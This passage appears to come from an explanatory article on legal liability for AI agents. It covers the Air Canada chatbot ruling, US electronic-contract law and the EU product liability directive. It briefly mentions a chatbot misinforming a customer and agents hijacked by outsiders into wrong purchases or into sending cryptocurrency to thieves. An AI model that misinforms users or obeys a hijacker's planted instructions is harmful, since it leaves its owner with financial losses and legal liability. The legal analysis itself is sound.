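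The clearest legal point is that an agent can't itself be held responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a company's own chatbot, not a customer's agent. The Indian law firm AMLEGALS nevertheless expects courts to look for a responsible human, and warns that this will be the agent's owner.

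US law on contracts made by software agents is also fairly settled. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. An owner whose agent buys the wrong concert ticket therefore can't escape the purchase just by saying nobody approved it. It is less clear whether the owner must pay if a stranger hijacked the agent, especially if the seller was involved in the hijacking.

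A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers, including software developers, liable for some kinds of harm caused by defects. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the victim just because an outsider exploited the defect. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the OpenClaw Foundation. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data but not purely financial losses, so it may not help an owner whose agent sends cryptocurrency to a thief. Courts will still have to decide whether vulnerability to an attack that no developer knows how to prevent completely makes an agent defective.
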